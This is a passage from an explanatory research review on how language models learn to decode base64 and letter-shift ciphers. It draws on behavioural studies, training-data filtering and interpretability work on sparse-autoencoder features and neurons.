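Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues is closer to base64. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. People group digits from the right, as 1, 000 and 000, so each group counts ones, thousands, millions and so on. When Zheng and colleagues split the numbers from the right, the same model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A similar experiment on base64 would feed an open model the string one character at a time, or in aligned groups where the vocabulary has them, and test whether it decodes more accurately.

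The evidence for the conversion into letters comes from models' behaviour. *LLMs Understand Base64* points out that neither tokenization nor the starting vectors turn four base64 characters into three plain ones, so the layers have to do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success on random strings of about 130 characters shows that a network can do this conversion. *Base64Bench* leaves how it does so for other researchers to study.

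### Arithmetic or a table

A network could convert a group by arithmetic. If v₁ to v₄ are the values of its four characters, the byte values of the three letters are:

first letter = 4 × v₁ + ⌊v₂ / 16⌋

second letter = 16 × (v₂ mod 16) + ⌊v₃ / 4⌋

third letter = 64 × (v₃ mod 4) + v₄

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod" gives the remainder of a division. For `IGNh`, the values are 8, 6, 13 and 33. The formulas give 32, 99 and 97, which are the byte values of a space, "c" and "a".

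This design needs little memory because the network only has to store 64 character values and a few operations, which work on any string, including random ones. But it has to complete the earlier steps first, because the formulas can't be applied without the exact characters and their places in the group.

The alternative is to memorise which group stands for which three letters. The size of the table depends on what it has to cover:

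| Groups in the table | Calculation | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| All possible groups | 64⁴ | 16,777,216 |
| Any three printable characters | 95³ | 857,375 |
| Three letters or digits | 62³ | 238,328 |
| Three lower-case letters or spaces | 27³ | 19,683 |

The smallest table, with 19,683 entries, is modest for a language model, since LLaMA3-8B already stores a separate vector for each of its 128,256 tokens. Many of the entries would hardly matter, because English rarely uses combinations like "qzx". Text would use little of the largest table, because nearly all its entries stand for bytes that occur only in images and other data.

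A table needs far more entries to decode random strings than English, because every combination of three characters is equally likely. A string of 130 letters and digits takes about 43 of these groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58% of such strings entirely correctly. To match that, a table would need nearly 99% of the possible combinations, or about 235,000 entries. That is small compared with billions of parameters, but the model would have to learn each entry from examples, and most of those combinations are rare in ordinary text.

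Misaligned tokens complicate the table further, because what a token decodes to can depend on where it starts in a group of four characters. In `dmFu`, which encodes "van", the token `dm` starts the group and gives the "v" and the first four bits of the "a". In `YXdmdWw=`, which encodes "awful", `dm` ends the first group and gives the last four bits of the "w" and the whole "f". The table would need a separate entry for each position where a token can start, and the network would still have to join letters split between tokens. If the network instead splits the tokens into characters and regroups them in fours, it has to do the same preparation as for the arithmetic.

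A mixture of the two designs would need a smaller table than one that stores whole groups. Each plain letter depends on only two neighbouring base64 characters, so a table of all pairs for each of the three letters in a group would have 3 × 64² = 12,288 entries. This is smaller than the table for lower-case text, and it would decode any group. With such a table, there is little practical difference between remembering the conversion and calculating it.

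A network could also memorise the encoded forms of whole words instead of decoding each group, much as YARA finds a string by searching for its encoded forms. For 10,000 words, that takes 30,000 entries, before counting capitals. Such a network wouldn't need to work out where the groups begin. It could read most of an ordinary question, but it would confuse short words like "cat" and "saw" unless the context distinguished them, and it couldn't decode a random password. A model could learn word forms for common text and a more general method for the rest. What it learns depends on the base64 in its training data.

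## What training teaches: rules, memorised pieces and guesses

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text and computer code, and both contain base64. *LLMs Understand Base64* gives this as the likely source of models' ability to read it. *Faster Base64 Encoding and Decoding Using AVX2 Instructions* (2017) estimated that people load billions of pages containing base64 every day.

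Much of the base64 on web pages encodes embedded images, in strings that start with text such as `data:image/gif;base64,`. Programs also put base64 into JSON and XML files, two text formats for exchanging data, and databases such as MongoDB and Elasticsearch accept binary data as base64. Email attachments, website certificates and login tokens contain it too. Tutorials and forum posts often print a short text next to its encoding.

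These sources teach different things. An embedded image decodes to bytes that make no sense as text, so a model can learn little from it beyond fixed openings. One such opening is `R0lGODlh`, which encodes "GIF89a", the label at the start of many GIF files. Login tokens are more useful because many contain encoded text. They often open with `eyJ`, which encodes `{"` and the first two bits of a letter. Tutorials are probably the most useful, since they show the plain text and the base64 together.

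### What developers filter out

Developers remove some of this material before training. The filter described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a paper on an open family of models for code, detects runs of at least 64 base64 characters. It deletes a file if one of these runs is longer than 1,024 characters or if together they fill more than half of the file. Ng's question about France is exactly 64 characters long in base64, so the filter would detect it but would keep a source file of ordinary length that contained it.

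*OpenCoder* (2024), which describes another code model, has a rule against files in which long unbroken sequences of characters make up too much of the text. It explains that such sequences often indicate "meaningless content such as base64 data".

The rules for general web text are less specific. *Olmo 3* (2025) started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept about 15% of them. Its filters remove documents that are very short, very long or repetitive, that have too few letters and digits, or that don't appear to be in English. An English tutorial with a few encoded examples could pass them all. An embedded image probably wouldn't reach the filters, because the first step extracts a page's text and normally discards the code around it.

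If other developers filter in similar ways, models train on fewer long blocks of encoded data and relatively more short strings with an explanation nearby. It is hard to say how many examples that leaves.

### Why learning the code pays

*LLMs Understand Base64*, which Florian Hartmann published in March 2024, argues that a model learns base64 because this helps it predict web pages. Training penalises the model by −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty grows as p falls.

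Suppose a page prints "What is 2 + 3?" followed by its encoding, `V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8=`. A model that assigns equal probability to all 64 characters has a loss of log₂ 64 = 6 bits per character, or 114 bits for the 19 characters before the equals sign. The loss is close to zero for a model that can encode text in base64, because the plain text determines every character.

If the page prints the encoded string before the plain text, decoding helps the model predict the plain text. Chat models are trained to predict the next token, not to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text as Hartmann describes, so the order on the page determines whether they practise encoding or decoding. Decoding helps even if the plain text never appears. After `IEZyYW5j`, which encodes " Franc", a model that can decode will predict `Z`, the first character of an encoded "e".

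Memorising whole strings would also reduce the penalty, but only for strings that come up again, and the model would have to store each one separately. Hartmann compares learning the rule to compression because one short procedure replaces any number of stored pairs.

This is a good argument against memorising whole strings, but a much weaker one against memorising a table of short pieces, because such a table takes up little of a model's capacity. According to *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, an explainer of research on the subject, GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A table of all 19,683 combinations of three lower-case letters or spaces needs 24 bits per entry for the four base64 characters, or about 472,000 bits in total. Storing it would take about 131,000 parameters, and a model may have billions.

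It is also unclear whether training finds the general solution early or late. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes evidence that networks tend to learn simpler functions first, which would favour learning a compact rule early. But *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?* recounts a 2021 discovery that tiny models first memorised their training examples and only much later, suddenly, began to solve new ones. The explainer on memorisation also describes models filling their capacity before they generalise. None of this work is about base64. One could test the order directly by giving versions of an open model, saved at several stages of training, both common words and random strings to decode.

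### Common and rare shifts

A model might decode base64 by applying a general rule, by recalling memorised pieces, or by guessing the text from context. A general rule should work equally well on familiar and unfamiliar text. Recall should work only for encoded strings that were common in training. Guessing should work best when the correct text is predictable, and its mistakes should still be plausible text.

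Base64 is an awkward code for testing this because nearly everyone uses the same table. Caesar ciphers are more convenient because all 25 possible shifts require the same procedure, but only a few are common. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) counted how often each shift occurs in C4, a large collection of web text. The most common were 1 (the simplest example), 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and 13 (ROT-13, which online forums use to hide spoilers). A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

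For each shift, they then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a hundred encrypted sentences from a news site. The prompt named the shift and included an example, and the models had to answer without working through the letters first. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half correctly with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

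GPT-4 seems to have learned three separate ciphers rather than a general rule for shifting letters, because a model that knew the rule would not fail at a shift of 2 after succeeding at 1 and 3. Frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's performance, as 13 was by far the most common shift in C4 but not the one GPT-4 handled best. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from C4, or that the kind of document matters, since shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, while ROT-13 appears mostly on forums.

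The second experiment kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences. Some were ordinary, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others were grammatical but odd ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and the rest were the odd sentences with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain this effect with Bayes' rule:

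P(plain text | encoded text) ∝ P(encoded text | plain text) × P(plain text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate plain text fits the encoded string. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, it is one for the correct text and zero for all others, so the second factor, how likely the text is in general, makes no difference. If a model knows the cipher only roughly, several candidates fit, and the likelier one tends to win. (The model doesn't have to calculate these factors separately for its answers to follow this pattern.)

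The errors fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced a single word with an unlikely one, GPT-4 often changed it back, turning "owl" into "own" in "a bridge of their owl" and "otters" into "others" in "collaborate with otters". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of "To be or not to be". Its answers for that shift averaged 68.4 single-character edits from the correct text, compared with 3.4 for ROT-13. With a shift of 2, words from the prompt about ciphers appeared in the output. One sentence about a decision and the political climate became "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time."

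In these tests, GPT-4 combined memory with guessing and showed little sign of a general rule. The tests don't settle whether the same is true of base64, because later models decode random base64 strings that nobody could guess. A closer test for base64 would shuffle the 64-character table and give the model the new table in the prompt. The conversion would be no more complicated, but memorised pieces such as `eyJ` would be useless.

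### What changes when the model writes out its steps

When a model decodes one letter at a time, it behaves more as if it were following a rule. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When it wrote out each letter before giving the whole word, its average score rose to 32%.

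Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as expected if the model counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips. It can undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter one place forward instead of 25 places back, so a shift of n requires counting the smaller of n and 26 − n places. A shift of 13 should therefore be the hardest, but accuracy had a peak there, presumably because ROT-13 was familiar. Guessing also played a part, since GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the correct word was. All three accounts are therefore partly right for the same model and task.

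The written steps also show how memory and guessing can override a calculation. With ROT-13 and common words, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in its steps and still gave the correct word in 55 of 100 cases. With a shift of 4, this happened in 34 cases. When the correct answers were nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw", it happened in 19 cases with ROT-13 and 1 with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for ROT-13 the model may have a second route, straight from the encoded word to the answer, which can correct mistakes in the steps.

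GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, since it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. But when the researchers told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell back to about the level without steps. More passes through the network weren't enough; it needed the intermediate results in its context. A model that answers a base64 question directly has no written letters to use, so success with written steps is weak evidence that it can decode silently.

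These effects are weaker in reasoning models but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show…*, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most probable texts but only 47% of the least probable. When the text was probable, it handled a shift of 12 as well as the more common shift of 13, but it did worse with 12 on less probable text. Even where accuracy was about the same, it used far more reasoning tokens for a shift of 12.

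Rare ciphers can also be hard for other reasons. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes models' difficulty with the Bacon cipher, which replaces each letter with a group of five, partly to its rarity in training data. But encryption also increased the average text from 96 tokens to 760. A fairer comparison is between the Caesar cipher and Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. Both need about two and a half times as many tokens as plain text, but Atbash is less common. The results suggest that reasoning models adapt better to the rarer cipher, though they still did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

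### A shift of 118,784

A test from March 2025 complicates the idea that models decode only what was common in training. Unicode, the standard list of characters, gives each character a number ("a" is 97). *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) added a fixed amount to the number of every character in a message, which turned it into other symbols. Unlike in a normal Caesar cipher, the letters didn't wrap around after "z". The prompt asked for only the decoded message and didn't give the shift, and the models had no reasoning tokens.

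Claude 3.7 Sonnet could work out small shifts by itself and decode the message, but its success rate fell as the shift moved away from zero. Each shift was tested on only six messages, so the individual rates are rough. Still, one would expect this decline if the model had seen mainly small shifts in training.

Decoding was nearly perfect, however, with a shift of 118,784, which turns ordinary letters into symbols from Byzantine musical notation. According to the post, Erziev (2025) discovered that Claude, GPT-4o and other models can read and write messages in such symbols. A model is unlikely to have seen much English written this way.

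Part of the explanation may be how tokenizers handle these symbols. The post examined o200k, a public tokenizer from OpenAI, which splits nearly every symbol in the relevant range into three tokens. The first two are always the same, so only the third identifies the letter. The third token's number in the tokenizer's list goes up by one from each letter to the next, except at "m". In effect, the model receives a simple substitution cipher. Base64 is much less convenient because its tokens don't line up with the letters.

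The author calls this only a vague hint, because a model doesn't have access to the numbers of its tokens. Claude's tokenizer also isn't public. Shifts larger by one or two stopped working, although GPT-4o kept some ability when the shift was one larger. This suggests that the models learned a mapping for this particular range of symbols rather than a rule for arbitrary shifts. Daniel Paleka, a reader of the post, pointed out that the last byte of each symbol is 64 higher than the byte for the plain letter. A model that had learned this relation from other data might be able to reuse it here, but the post leaves open why models learned it.

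How often an encoding appears in training therefore imperfectly predicts whether a model can read it. The model may be able to use something it learned for another purpose, and an encoding that looks unusual to people may be simple after tokenization.

### Ciphers learned from the prompt

Training could also give models the more general skill of picking up an unfamiliar code from examples. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing many of the words in a text with unrelated ones. In one version, each replaced word always got the same replacement, so "school" might always become "apple". In the other, each occurrence got a new random replacement, which made the original impossible to recover. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a model gains from the consistency.

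The models saw solved examples and then had to solve a new case. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on judging whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, with 60% of the vocabulary replaced:

| Examples in the prompt | Random replacement | Consistent replacement | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 67.8% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 61.8% | 67.6% | 5.8 |
| 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% | 10.1 |

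With 20 examples, consistent replacement gave better results in 13 of 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. Most of the gains were below six points, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B didn't gain more than the 8B model. Fang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that models learn the cipher. But a model might also improve by associating a replacement word with positive reviews, without recovering the original word.

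A very small model can learn to decode letters if it trains on nothing else. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on texts in which each encrypted letter came with its plain letter. Every text used a new random substitution alphabet. There are 26!, or about 2⁸⁸, such alphabets, so the model couldn't memorise them. It learned to decode new alphabets, even when the text was random letters, though it needed more examples for those.

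Korrapati and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general algorithm, but the algorithm may be quite basic. A simple program that looks up letters that have already appeared and guesses a common letter for the rest did almost as well. Looking up a pair in the prompt is also much easier than decoding base64, where the prompt usually contains no pairs and the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

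Large general-purpose models still have trouble translating languages written in an unfamiliar cipher. *Rashid* disguised ten languages by substituting their letters and gave GPT-5.1 word lists, sample translations and notes on grammar. These helped it translate into English, but hardly helped it write in the disguised languages. Even with all the materials, only 11.9% of its translations into English scored above the lowest mark on a measure of translation errors, and only 1% did in the other direction. Models' fluency in base64 must come mostly from training, since even GPT-5.1 can't pick up an unfamiliar code nearly as well from a prompt.

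### Why a model answers instead of decoding

Learning to decode encoded questions helps a model predict web pages, but learning to answer them helps little, because in a tutorial an encoded question is usually followed by the decoded question or an explanation, and rarely by the answer.

Hartmann guesses that the habit of answering encoded questions comes from fine-tuning, the later training stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. A chat model that receives a question in French or German answers it and translates it only on request, so it may treat base64 as one more language. This is plausible, but it assumes that an encoded question triggers the same learned behaviour as a plain one. That would be easier to explain if the network converts both into nearly the same internal state than if it only recognises a few words. Behaviour that developers taught models using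 plain text has not always carried over to encoded input.

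## Internal features that respond to base64

Behavioural tests don't show what a model detects in an encoded string on the way to its answer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic took the first detailed look inside a model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer, far too small to hold a conversation, and catalogued its features. Several respond to base64, and one seems to respond only to base64 that encodes readable text.

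The model had trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text and code. The researchers studied the part of its layer that processes each position separately. This part has 512 neurons, units that each produce one number per token, and most were hard to interpret. For example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, the small networks that break internal vectors into features, on 8 billion samples of the neurons' output. They call an autoencoder's set of features a dictionary, and they made several dictionaries from the same model, with sizes including 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features.

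### One feature becomes three

The smallest dictionary has one base64 feature, which is active on all the tokens of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 has three, which together cover roughly the same tokens:

| Feature | Dictionary size | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/45 | 512 | all base64 |
| A/1/2357 | 4,096 | base64, mainly letters |
| A/1/2364 | 4,096 | base64, mainly digits |
| A/1/1544 | 4,096 | base64 that encodes readable text |

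In these names, the letter stands for the model, the first number for the dictionary and the second for the feature. The 16,384-feature dictionary has many more base64 features. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and also saw it with other kinds of text.

The split between letters and digits comes from the tokenizer, not from the data that base64 encodes. The first two features in the larger dictionary make mostly the same next tokens more likely, but the digit feature raises the probability of other digits much less. Bricken and colleagues explain this with the string `Bq89mp`, which the tokenizer cuts into `Bq`, `89` and `mp` because it joins neighbouring digits into one token. If the model receives a lone `8`, the next character is therefore very unlikely to be a digit, even in a random string. Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits, so ruling them out reduces the uncertainty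 about the next character by log₂(64/54), or about a quarter of a bit.

A/1/1544 was harder to explain because it was active on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious pattern. The first clue was its particularly strong response to the token `ICAgICAg`, which encodes six spaces in a row. Long runs of spaces are common in indented computer code. The offset problem doesn't affect them because all the bytes are the same, so the middle of a run is encoded as `ICAgICAg` wherever the run starts in a three-byte group.

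The researchers then decoded the examples on which each of the three features was most active. Because an example can begin in the middle of a group, they searched each one for the substring that decoded to the most printable characters. The top examples for A/1/1544 contained substrings that decode to text, but none of the top examples for the other two features did.

The search for the best substring probably did not produce a false hit here, although such searches can. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable characters, so a random group decodes to three printable characters about 5% of the time. Six such groups in a row would occur by chance about once in 56 million tries. The same search also found nothing in the examples for the other two features, which serve as a control.

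This evidence is limited because it comes only from the strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated roles seem to have a single role if you look only at their top examples. It is less clear what A/1/1544 does when it is weakly active, or how much encoded text it misses.

### Tests of the main base64 feature

The researchers tested A/1/2357 more thoroughly. To check whether it is active only on base64, they needed an automatic measure of how much a string looks like base64. They used the logarithm of a ratio:

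score = log( P(string | base64) / P(string) )

The upper probability assumes the string is random base64, so each character has a probability of 1/64. The lower one is the product of the frequencies of the string's tokens in the training data. If the string is base64, a two-character token has a probability of 1/64², or 1 in 4,096. A token that appears more often than that in general text is evidence against base64, and a rarer one is evidence for it.

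By this measure, the feature was quite specific to base64, but the correlation between the score and the feature's activity was only 0.38, compared with 0.74 in a similar test of an Arabic script feature. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mostly to the score, which is also high for hexadecimal strings, although the model has a separate feature (A/1/3817) for those.

*Towards Monosemanticity* also calculates the feature's effect on the output from the model's weights, which is possible because a feature in a one-layer model acts almost directly on the scores of the next tokens. A/1/2357 raises the scores of a distinct group of tokens that are typical of base64. The three base64 features favour tokens such as `zf`, `mF` and `Gp`. The group has no sharp boundary because some base64 tokens also occur elsewhere, such as `fr`, an abbreviation for French.

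Such effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature. The autoencoder was trained only on the neurons' output, without information about which tokens a feature would make more likely, so it could have learned a pattern in the data that the rest of the model doesn't use.

Two interventions support the same conclusion. In the first, ablation, the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution at every position and ran the rest of the model. This lowered the probability of the tokens the feature normally supports. In the second, they held a feature at a high value and let the model write. Their most detailed example is the Arabic feature, which they set to its highest observed value after a list of the numbers 1 to 10. They report that forcing the base64 feature also made the output look like base64. The effect can sustain itself, because a base64 feature makes tokens such as `Qg`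 and `zA` more likely, and these activate it again at the next step. The resulting text can look like base64 without encoding anything.

No single neuron matched the feature. The neuron that tracked it most closely had a correlation of only 0.18 with it, and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with it at 0.85, so the feature wasn't an accident of one training run. The researchers found base64 features so reliably that they came to use them to check that an autoencoder was working.

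### What one layer can tell about a string

These results show that even a one-layer model detects base64 and uses this to predict more of it. If the interpretation of feature A/1/1544 is right, the model also distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data, such as images and keys.

It could do this without decoding any letters. When the original text contains only lower-case letters and spaces, only eight characters can start a four-character base64 group, so they make up at least a quarter of the encoded string, compared with about an eighth of a random one. Attention can average over the preceding tokens, and a neuron can respond if the average contains enough of the tokens that are common in encoded text.

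Learning the distinction also helps a model predict the next token, because encoded text continues with different tokens from an encoded key. Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in a one-layer model can be described by the input that activates it or by the output it makes more likely. One could describe A/1/1544 as "this base64 encodes text" or as "expect tokens that are common in encoded text", which sounds much less like understanding.

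The dictionary of 4,096 features is incomplete. When the researchers replaced the neurons' output with the version rebuilt from those features, the model lost 21% of the benefit it normally gets from those neurons. A missing feature for an encoded "cat", for example, therefore wouldn't prove that the model can't read the word. But there is little reason to expect such a small network to read base64, since models with 8 billion parameters could barely do it in *Base64Bench*.

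### Base64 features in larger open models

Researchers have since trained autoencoders on much larger models, and Neuronpedia lists base64 features for some of them. The Gemma 2 27B feature labelled "base64 encoding" seems to respond more to writing about base64 than to encoded strings. Two other tokens that it promotes fit this reading. One is "6", which would be useful just after "base", when the model is about to write "base64". The other is `-*-`, which programmers put around notes at the top of a file, often to state its text encoding. The feature is active on 0.031% of tokens, or about one in 3,200.

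A feature from layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a better candidate for a detector of base64 itself. Neuronpedia describes it as active on long runs of base64 characters, such as the contents of PEM blocks, a text format for storing keys and certificates. It is active on 0.013% of tokens. Its highest-scoring tokens are not very informative. The first is `Ign`, which might be a piece of base64 or the start of "Ignore", and the others include "htmlentities", "intrusive" and "freezes". Their scores are all below 0.1, while the top scores for the Gemma feature are close to 0.9. However, scores from different models aren't strictly comparable.

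The Llama feature may still be useful even though its direct effects on the next token are weak. Layer 11 is about a third of the way through the model, so a feature there can also act through the later layers, and a direct calculation of its effect on the output leaves this out. The one-layer model had no later layers, so this limitation didn't apply to it.

Neither entry shows examples of text that activated the feature, so readers can't check the descriptions there. The entries also don't establish whether these models have a counterpart to A/1/1544. The contents of PEM blocks are mostly binary data, so a feature that responds to them could respond the same way to encoded text and noise. Feeding the Llama model both encoded sentences and random strings would show whether this feature, or another one nearby, responds differently to the two.

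### Are split features real?

It is hard to say how many base64 features the model has if the number depends on the size of the dictionary. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a short summary of the 2023 work, compares dictionary size to a "knob" that sets the resolution. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". These would often come in tight clusters with similar effects on the output, and a small dictionary would merge each cluster into one broader feature. On this view, A/0/45 combines several true features.

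Splitting may instead come from the way the autoencoder is trained. Training penalizes both errors in rebuilding the vectors and the total activity of the features. Suppose the model represents "base64" and "digit" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each has a total activity of 2 on a digit in a base64 string. A single feature for "digit in base64", pointing diagonally between the two, needs an activity of only √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same vector. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the activity penalty by learning a combined feature, even if the model represents the two parts separately.

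Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may favor combined features too strongly, but they think some of these features are real, because a combined feature lets the model make a sharper prediction than adding the effects of two general features would. This is a good argument for the word "the" in a physics paper, where the model should predict physics nouns in particular, but it is less convincing for the digits. If the tokenizer also joins digits outside base64, a general digit feature could suppress a second digit everywhere, and adding it to a general base64 feature would give about the right prediction.

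Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give evidence that splitting is often temporary. They propose that a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. A broad feature that disappears in a larger dictionary should therefore return in a still larger one. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and don't generate text. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary.

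One of their examples resembles the base64 case, in which A/1/2357 is the main feature but misses single digits because A/1/2364 covers them. With 512 features, the dictionary had a feature for the prefix "a", which was active on 96% of the "ab" cases. With 2,048, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, and a new "ab" feature covered most of the rest. In the largest dictionaries, the general "a" feature was again active on more of the "ab" cases.

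The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on how many features can be active at once. If this also holds for models that write text, a larger dictionary with a looser limit should contain a general base64 feature without gaps, alongside features for what is special about digits or encoded text. Researchers could test this on the 2023 model without first settling the theory.

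The dispute affects the features' boundaries more than the main finding about base64. Even if A/1/1544 is a mixture of a general base64 feature and something else, that other part must distinguish strings that encode text from strings that don't, because the mixture does. The neurons' output contains this information either way, but it is uncertain whether the model treats "base64 that encodes text" as a unit.

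### The return to single neurons

Researchers wouldn't have to choose a dictionary size if they could interpret the neurons directly, because the model's design fixes the number of neurons. But in 2023, interpreting neurons directly seemed hopeless. One of Bricken's co-authors rated features and neurons for clarity on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for samples of the features' activity and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis about what a typical neuron did.

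Several studies from 2026 make a stronger case for analysing individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. In his view, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things usually started by responding to one thing and then came to respond to similar ones.

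The neuron that came closest to the 2023 base64 feature may be an example of this. Base64, code, HTML labels and web addresses often appear together in web pages and source files, so they are a less arbitrary mixture than they seem. Bricken and colleagues found that this neuron raises the scores of file name endings more than those of base64 tokens. It might be a neuron for technical text in general, which would make it coarse but still coherent. The model has only 512 neurons, so it could hardly have a separate one for every format.

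Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give another reason why neurons can seem to mix unrelated concepts more than they do. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

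Even if individual neurons are easy to interpret, a model could use too many of them for a clear explanation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

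Neurons are useful for studying base64 because they can't be a product of the autoencoder's penalty. A researcher could give an open model base64-encoded sentences and keys, find neurons that are active only on the sentences, and switch them off. If the model then treated the sentences like keys, the result would confirm the distinction inferred from A/1/1544 without relying on a dictionary. If the model were large enough to decode base64, the same experiment could show whether it needs those neurons to recover the words.

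## Following the decoding of ciphers through the layers

The 2023 feature for readable base64 separates encoded text from noise, but it doesn't show which words a string contains. Finding where a model recovers the words requires following the string's content from layer to layer. Researchers have done this thoroughly for ordinary words split into several tokens, roughly for a few ciphers, and hardly at all for base64.

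### How a model assembles a word from fragments

A model often receives a word as several tokens, even in plain English. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the idea that early layers put these pieces back together comes from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who called the process de-tokenization.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the idea on four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the closest match was the original whole word in more than 80% of cases. For words with a typo, the figure was about 40%.

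Rarer words have no token of their own, so their hidden states can't be compared with a whole-word vector. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state from each word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the correct word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's hidden state produced the correct word. The model seems to have an internal vocabulary that is larger than the tokenizer's but has gaps.

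Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find which parts of the network do this. They split words in two and measured the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the hidden state at the second piece and the hidden state for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 between "po" + "or" and "poor", but only 0.48 between "err" + "or" and "error".

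Both splits end in the same piece, so any difference at "or" must come from the piece before it. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the other run's word. The same replacement closed only about 6% of the gap for pairs of ordinary two-word phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat".

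Busigin and Pinter also tested pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the output of the layer's other part, which works on one position at a time, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the other part of the layer combines it with the current one. In words of up to six pieces, the middle positions pass information along and the combination still happens at the last piece. All twelve models they tested do this within roughly the first 6 to 30% of their layers.

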